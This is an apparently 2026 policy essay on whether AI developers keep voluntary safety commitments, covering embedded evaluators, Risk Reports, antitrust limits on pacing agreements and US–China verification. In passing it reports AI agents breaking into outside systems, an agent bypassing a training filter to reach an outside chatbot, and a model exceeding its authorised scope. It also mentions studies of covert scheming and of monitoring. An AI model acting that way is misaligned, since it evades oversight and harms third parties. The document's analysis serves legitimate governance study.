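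Without a standard, people looked for other motives. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and Hegseth welcomed the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the evidence for a vendetta against Anthropic is mixed, because the administration lifted the controls within three weeks and also asked OpenAI to accept limits. A written explanation in June would have made the suspicion easier to test.

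Anthropic, with help from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed part of the missing standard. The proposal would score a bypass on how much it adds to tools people already have, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic and the government disagreed over the first criterion. Because the companies the scale would protect drew it up, it needs an independent scorer. CAISI is an obvious candidate, but export law doesn't require the Commerce Secretary to follow its findings.

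On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also concluded that Congress would have to create a statutory process if the federal government meant to switch models on and off. A statute could let officials act almost as quickly as they do now by allowing them to block a model for a few days before giving written reasons that a judge could review. In June, Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had banned its model to get it back, and it made promises about future models while Fable 5 was still offline.

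## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Companies make most of their safety promises under much less pressure than Anthropic faced in June, and the six that signed the White House Accord face no specific penalty for breaking it. The administration's approach therefore depends on whether companies keep promises that nobody can easily enforce.

### The 2023 White House commitments

The Accord has a precedent from July 2023, when the Biden White House persuaded seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and publish what their models can and can't do. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same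 issues, and they remained in place after Biden's executive order was revoked.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They used the wording of the eight commitments to break them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

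The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, took the top six places. Companies scored worst by far on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Two of those 11, Meta and Nvidia, signed the Accord in 2026.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason to withhold security details that could help thieves. Some signatories mostly don't develop models, so they had few model weights to protect. The scores could also be too high, because Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports. A company that described a practice well and then neglected it would still get the point.

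The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since OpenAI might have tested its models without them. The 53% is closer to a measure of disclosure than of compliance. Wang and colleagues blame the scheme's design, because the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did. They recommend precise commitments that fit each company's business and a way for the public to verify them, such as a report six months after signing.

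### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise to stop profitable work is harder to keep than a promise to publish a report. Anthropic made the harder kind of promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). If its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards were adequate. A later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor had gone ahead without equivalent ones.

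Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for safety work, and on regular Risk Reports about the dangers of the company's models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone if the company's competitors raced ahead. If careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. This argument is sound, and Amodei now makes much the same one for a law. But it leaves Anthropic with a promise to pause only when pausing would put it at the least disadvantage.

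Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, the evaluation organisation, found the change understandable but told Time that without fixed triggers the danger could grow slowly, with no single moment that would set off an alarm.

Anthropic revised the promise in public, which is better than breaking it in secret. The company had always been free to revise it, and a government that relied on the promise could not have enforced it.

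### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work later in the year, after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success.

| What the company stopped | How long | What ended it, or would end it | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI |
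| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | OpenAI's decision | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments, disclosed August 31 | Anthropic's decision | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | From about September 25, with no end date announced | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
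| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved, as reported September 28 | OpenAI's decision | Anyone, for the public release only |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January | The date Anthropic chose | METR staff with access to internal systems |

The dates for OpenAI's August pauses come mainly from its September post *Path to Astra*. Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, linked the September pause to an agent that bypassed an internet filter during training on September 20 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to the summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites.

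OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a voluntary commitment can work. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a major product, in keeping with its preparedness framework. Customers can see that the model is not for sale, but they can't tell whether OpenAI's staff are using it to build the next one.

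OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. The FTC and a Senate committee were investigating AI companies, and another break-in would have been very expensive. The restraint was still real, but it may not last once the attention fades.

Companies' written promises did not reliably predict what they did. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments about six months after deleting its general promise to pause. Most of these pauses followed an embarrassing incident, whereas Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy was supposed to stop work before anything went wrong. The company that caused the problem also decided when it was safe to resume.

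### Who the evaluators are, and who pays them

Embedded evaluators could make a pause easier to verify, because someone outside the company's chain of command would see whether the work had stopped. Anthropic announced its first full arrangement for embedded evaluators on October 15, a month after Amodei promised one.

Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

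Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic fears leaks about its architecture because METR also works with other developers. For the same reason, METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it.

Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish its review. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also in talks that would allow Hugging Face, a victim of another laboratory's agents, to inspect Anthropic.

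METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free tokens (computing time on AI models) from the companies it studies. David Sacks and others have criticized its ties to Anthropic.

The consulting firm Accenture is a more difficult case, because Anthropic will fund its work directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such evaluations. The American Conservative describes this as Anthropic paying Accenture $1 billion, but the announcement doesn't say that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they examine. Accenture appears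 not to meet that standard, because it already had a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to business customers.

Anthropic agrees that in the long run funding for evaluators should come from a pooled fund or governments. Until then, it chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting one whose reports it dislikes.

OpenAI took longer and offered less. On November 16 it signed agreements with four organisations:

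- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two have provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
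- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman pledged in September. He notes that each assessor gets access based on what its study needs, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Apollo's terms include an unusual ban on publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but employees are often the people who know that a written safety procedure is being ignored. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

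*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating serious findings. A four-month project with two reports is a reasonable pilot, but it would leave OpenAI free to decide in the spring whether the assessors return.

### What happened when outsiders checked Anthropic's reports

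The Risk Reports that replaced Anthropic's promise to pause are only useful if they are accurate. METR has reviewed parts of two of them.

In May, METR (2026) examined the February report's claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence.

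In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

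The public statement was defensible, but it left out uncertainty that mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

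Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discloses that the company had changed its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. A company that sets its own threshold can also change that threshold as its models approach it, so someone else needs to judge whether each change is justified.

METR published a larger study on the same day as its August review. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, conducting about fifteen interviews with employees and analysing internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, although a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

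Most of the period METR measured came before Amodei's September call for a slowdown, so the result is a baseline rather than evidence that he broke a promise. If Anthropic's progress is still this fast in late 2027, its voluntary pacing will have achieved little.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's study. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also said the study began before the embedded-evaluator pledge and was separate from it.

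His second reason is a good one for anyone who favours pacing, since publishing a method for faster research would undermine it. But it justifies withholding the evidence only from competitors, not from a public authority bound by confidentiality.

Anthropic's terms for reviewers have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. The veto would have mattered only if the findings had been damaging, which is when readers would most need them.

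### What the Accord has produced so far

OpenAI describes its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Apollo and METR will examine some of the controls that the Accord's external auditors are meant to assess, but a short study of selected questions covers less than a full audit.

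It is too early to say whether the six signatories have kept their word, because the first deadlines in the task force's timetable fall on December 31. Having deadlines is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none. But a company could meet the requirement to announce a process for its controls by publishing a plan, and the public would again not know what the company had done. Asking every auditor to publish a summary within six months would fix much of this problem.

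### How a promise can acquire legal force

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may still owe damages under ordinary law. To win a negligence case, a victim generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused harm as a result. A public commitment can help show what reasonable care requires. If six leading developers promise to stop their test agents from reaching other people's systems, a jury may conclude that any reasonable developer would take that precaution, including one that never made the promise.

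Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most of the industry didn't supply them. An AI company therefore couldn't rely on meeting the Accord's minimum standards if a judge or jury thought those standards plainly too low.

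Plaintiffs can also use a company's own safety policy against it in court, although breaking an internal rule isn't automatically negligent. In many states, a company that undertakes to protect other people can be liable if it does so carelessly, particularly if those people relied on the protection. But courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, with no injuries and little damage, might therefore support only a weak claim, even if the developer had clearly broken a promise.

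Consumer-protection law applies more directly to broken promises and can lead to large penalties, but these may come years later. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises to users, and a settlement that became final in 2012 required the company to keep them but imposed no fine. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that settlement.

State attorneys general enforce similar laws. Crowell & Moring observes that state attorneys general and federal agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission, are investigating alleged AI harms more aggressively. The commission's interest matters to Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares, because investors can sue if false statements about safety practices affected the share price.

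These laws have the side effect of encouraging vague promises, because precise ones are easier to enforce. Lawyers will advise a company to say that it "aims to" isolate its agents. A company can also replace a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with the RSP, and a customer who read the new version would struggle to claim that the company had deceived him.

### Whether compulsory filings are more accurate

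Under SB 53, California can sue a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but the company can first weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the old promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy was probably never enforceable in California.

An early dispute over SB 53, a law meant to hold developers to their own safety frameworks, showed how much depends on the wording of those frameworks. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cyber risk, and the group said the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour that it hadn't put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that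 the safeguards were required only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

There is very little public evidence about the quality of the filings. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the state's public records law, and California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. The EU's evidence is not encouraging, since the incident reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not give the Commission an overall picture.

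Nobody can yet show that compulsory reports are more accurate than voluntary ones. The most detailed public check of a developer's report is METR's review of Anthropic's, which was possible because Anthropic chose to share the private version. A statute adds a remedy when the reader finds something missing. METR could only publish its disagreement, while the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions and can fine a company that withholds the answers.

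## Whether a joint slowdown needs a law

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because competitors could have used the time to get ahead. The AI company employees who signed the July open letter described the same problem as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). A company under that pressure may sincerely want everyone to slow down but still go as fast as it can.

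### An example with two developers

Suppose that companies A and B each decide every quarter whether to slow down or race. The table uses invented figures to show each company's quarterly earnings, in billions of dollars, minus an allowance for the harm an accident might do to that company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 3, B earns 13 |
| A races | A earns 13, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

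Each company earns 10 if both slow down and 6 if both race, so both would rather slow down together. But A earns 3 more by racing whatever B does: 13 instead of 10 if B slows down, and 6 instead of 3 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Under a voluntary accord, both companies promise to slow down, but the promise doesn't change what they would earn. Over a year, A earns 40 if it slows down as promised and 52 if it races without B ever noticing.

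A reporting law can expose the cheating, after which B stops slowing down and both earn 6 a quarter. A earns 31 over the year if B finds out after one quarter and 38 if B finds out after two, less in both cases than if it had kept its promise. If discovery takes three quarters, A earns 45, which is more than it would have earned by keeping its promise. An annual audit would therefore be too slow here, but honest quarterly reports would be fast enough.

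But a reporting law doesn't stop anyone from racing openly. If both companies are already racing, neither wants to stop first, because it would earn 3 while the other earned 13. The threat of retaliation also fails if one quarter of secret racing could win a permanent lead, since the cheater would no longer care what its rival did next. Companies that believe in rapid recursive self-improvement may think they are close to being able to win such a lead.

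A licence could set the pace for both companies, with an authority fining either one $8 billion for every quarter in which it goes faster. After the fine, racing would earn A $5 billion if B slows and lose it $2 billion if B races, so A would do better by slowing down whatever B does. A would no longer have to trust B, but it would have to believe that the authority will catch violations. If officials catch only one in three, the expected fine falls to about $2.7 billion and racing is again more profitable than slowing down.

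Real companies don't always face these payoffs. A company that feared an accident enough would slow down alone, and OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026 without an agreement. But most of those pauses lasted weeks, and the case for a binding rule is stronger for the year or two of slower progress that Amodei has in mind.

### What US antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't apply to a company that slows down on its own. David Sacks relied on that distinction in September when he said that companies were free to slow down alone but should expect no antitrust waiver. Under his position, A may slow down alone in the example, but it would then earn 3 while B earns 13.

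Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including price fixing and bare agreements to produce less, without considering their benefits. The Justice Department can prosecute these as crimes, with prison terms of up to ten years. Courts judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output and condemn it outright. The firm thinks a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company still setting its own timetable, would look very different.

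An agreement to slow down may be unlawful even if the companies have good motives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable. An AI company that defended a pacing agreement by saying the race was too dangerous would be making much the same argument.

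Companies can cooperate on safety in other ways with much less antitrust risk. Under a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC generally accept companies sharing technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that the same reasoning could cover model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but that discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of innovation come closer to violating antitrust law. A statute on joint research also offers some protection, though it suits a shared safety laboratory better than a promise to train fewer models. Companies could probably adopt most of the common safety standards in Amodei's second step today, but probably not the limits on the rate of progress.

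Companies that want more certainty can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. The process can be quick. In March 2020, both agencies promised to respond within seven days to requests about projects to fight the pandemic. But a letter doesn't stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing, though a court may find the agency's view persuasive.

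On September 18, four subscribers to AI services filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI). They want an injunction and three times their losses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint treats Amodei's September essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance, and it cites Lehane's confirmation that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

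The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and rivals who independently reach the same conclusion haven't made one. None of the statements Stan describes sets a speed, a date or a limit on training. Lehane's confirmation helps the plaintiffs more, but it would help much less if the companies discussed only security. The complaint also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was risky. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will have a reason to stop asking the government for permission.

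### Exemptions, and a way around them

In his essay, Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. An agency can promise not to sue, but only Congress can create an antitrust exemption that also stops private lawsuits. Congress has exempted farmers' cooperatives and much of the insurance business in this way.

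Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might also help. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies when the agreements serve national defence, and it gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate. Using it for a slowdown would stretch a statute designed mainly to get things produced, and a president who calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to try.

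A statute that sets the pace of AI development directly would avoid most of the antitrust problem. Each company would be obeying the law, so none would need an agreement with the others or an exemption for one. The companies could also lobby for the statute together, because the Supreme Court generally protects joint petitions to government, including those that would hurt competitors.

Officials have shown little interest in a waiver. In September FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory, but said on September 17 that none had asked (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*). Three weeks later, Law360's *Trump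 Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, which is much more than a waiver for certain conversations.

Mondaq found similar doubts among Democratic appointees. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about safety work, but that doesn't help a company that wants its rivals to slow down too.

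Antitrust guidance has also been scarce. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, the two agencies asked in February 2026 what should replace them and had issued nothing by July. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reported in September that the Trump administration was considering an update to the 2014 cyber guidance. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance on November 17, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One argued that the agencies have neither the mandate nor the expertise to balance competition against safety, which is a good reason to leave that choice to Congress.

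### The cartel objection

Two companies fixing prices would face a payoff table like A and B's. They would earn more by acting together, and each would be tempted to cheat. The table leaves out customers, so officials can't use it to tell a safety agreement from a cartel. A's extra $4 billion from joint restraint might come from avoided accidents, or from spending less on research while charging the same prices. Antitrust law exists to keep price-fixers in the bottom-right corner, where they compete, and officials have good reason to be suspicious when an industry asks to coordinate instead.

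Companies have used safety rules to block competitors before. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of its model electrical code. A plastic-pipe manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court upheld its victory in 1988. The newsletter aicentral describes a similar danger in AI, where companies that help set a safety threshold influence whether and when a competitor's model reaches the market. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a "ruse".

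Altman replied that the companies did not "need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start work on safety. Lehane compared the talks between laboratories to airlines' cooperation on safety. The comparison fits the sharing of incident reports and security techniques, but it doesn't extend to an agreement on pace. Airlines that share lessons from near misses still decide for themselves how many flights to sell, while laboratories that agreed on pace would give up a similar decision.

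The *Buist* plaintiffs make a different objection, which would apply even if every developer were sincere. They accept that AI development needs to slow for safety, but argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". One of the Chamber's experts similarly concluded that the developers have shown they lack the right incentives, and preferred regulation in advance.

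Amodei largely agrees that companies shouldn't decide alone. In his September essay, he argues that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that pacing would give people more time to deliberate. His November outline would leave the decisions to regulators. A statute on those lines would meet the objection, but until one exists, companies would set the limits themselves. An official who fears a cartel could insist that any interim agreement expire after a few months, let new companies join, and exclude discussion of prices and customers. Whether developers accepted those conditions would also help show how much they want a slowdown for its own sake.

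### Whether slowing down would lose the lead over China

A US licence would not bind Chinese developers. If B is a Chinese company, A earns 3 by slowing down alone, however well American officials enforce their law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

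Amodei replies that the United States can slow down and stay ahead if it restricts China's access to advanced chips and stops the theft of American models. Suppose American companies halve their speed for two years. They would make one year's progress in that time, and safety researchers would gain the extra year that Amodei wants. A Chinese rival moving at the Americans' original speed would gain 12 months on them, but if a chip shortage held it to three-quarters of that speed, it would gain only six. To stay ahead, the American companies would therefore need a lead of more than six months if the controls worked that well, and more than 12 if they didn't work at all.

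Security matters because a stolen model could wipe out the American lead overnight, however fast American developers were moving. Chinese developers can also copy some abilities through distillation. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to prevent this. Omeed Assefi, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, would not comment on their work but said his division monitored collaboration in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying, slower progress at the American frontier would slow them too, which supports Amodei's case.

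His argument depends on the controls lasting as long as the slowdown, and the administration has repeatedly changed course. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that licensing records show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips anyway while they developed their own, and were probably many years behind.

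On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. The same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

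Members of both parties want to make the limits on chip exports harder for a president to relax. In November they circulated text drawn from four bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, and both House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. One of the four, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and Chinese access to them over the internet. Another, the Chip Security Act, is meant to help officials check where exported chips end up. The push gained strength from allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, had helped supply restricted chips to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on November 23.

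A statute would make Amodei's promise of a protected lead more believable, but it would also add to Beijing's suspicion of his plan. According to Tom's Hardware, the state newspaper China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Controls are useful if China never agrees to slow down, but if it might agree, Washington could also offer to relax them.

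### The US–China dialogue

The two governments are talking about AI, though on narrower matters than the pace of development. They held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

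In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A warning that an agent has escaped is of little use unless someone on the other side is on duty to receive it, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

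Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of the technology (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). Officials scheduled the next round of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

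The announced results did not include a common pace. The incident channel could still be a useful start, because two governments that can't warn each other about an escaped AI agent are unlikely to agree on how to count training runs.

### What an international agreement would have to verify

Each country would need to detect cheating by the other in time to respond, as A and B do in the example. Large data centres are the easiest to monitor, because they use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites. Governments could declare their biggest clusters and keep records of who owns the advanced chips. Devices that report a chip's location would help, though China would hardly trust them if only the US controlled them.

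Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work without learning how to copy the model, probably by using computer logs that the operator could not alter. A developer might also split one run among several smaller sites. And any limit on computation would become outdated, as the thresholds in national laws do, unless the parties kept lowering it.

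Recursive self-improvement would be the hardest activity to check because an AI system designing its successor may use the same kind of computers as one answering customers' questions. Someone would need to see the company's research and talk to its staff, which is why Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any commitment. METR can do this at Anthropic because the company invited it. In a joint slowdown, Chinese and American companies would each have to admit people the other country's government trusted, even though both countries fear spies.

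The US government would also need legal authority to let inspectors into private companies. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress had to pass a separate law the following year to allow international inspections of American chemical plants. An AI agreement with compulsory inspections would almost certainly need a similar law, even if every American developer promised to cooperate.
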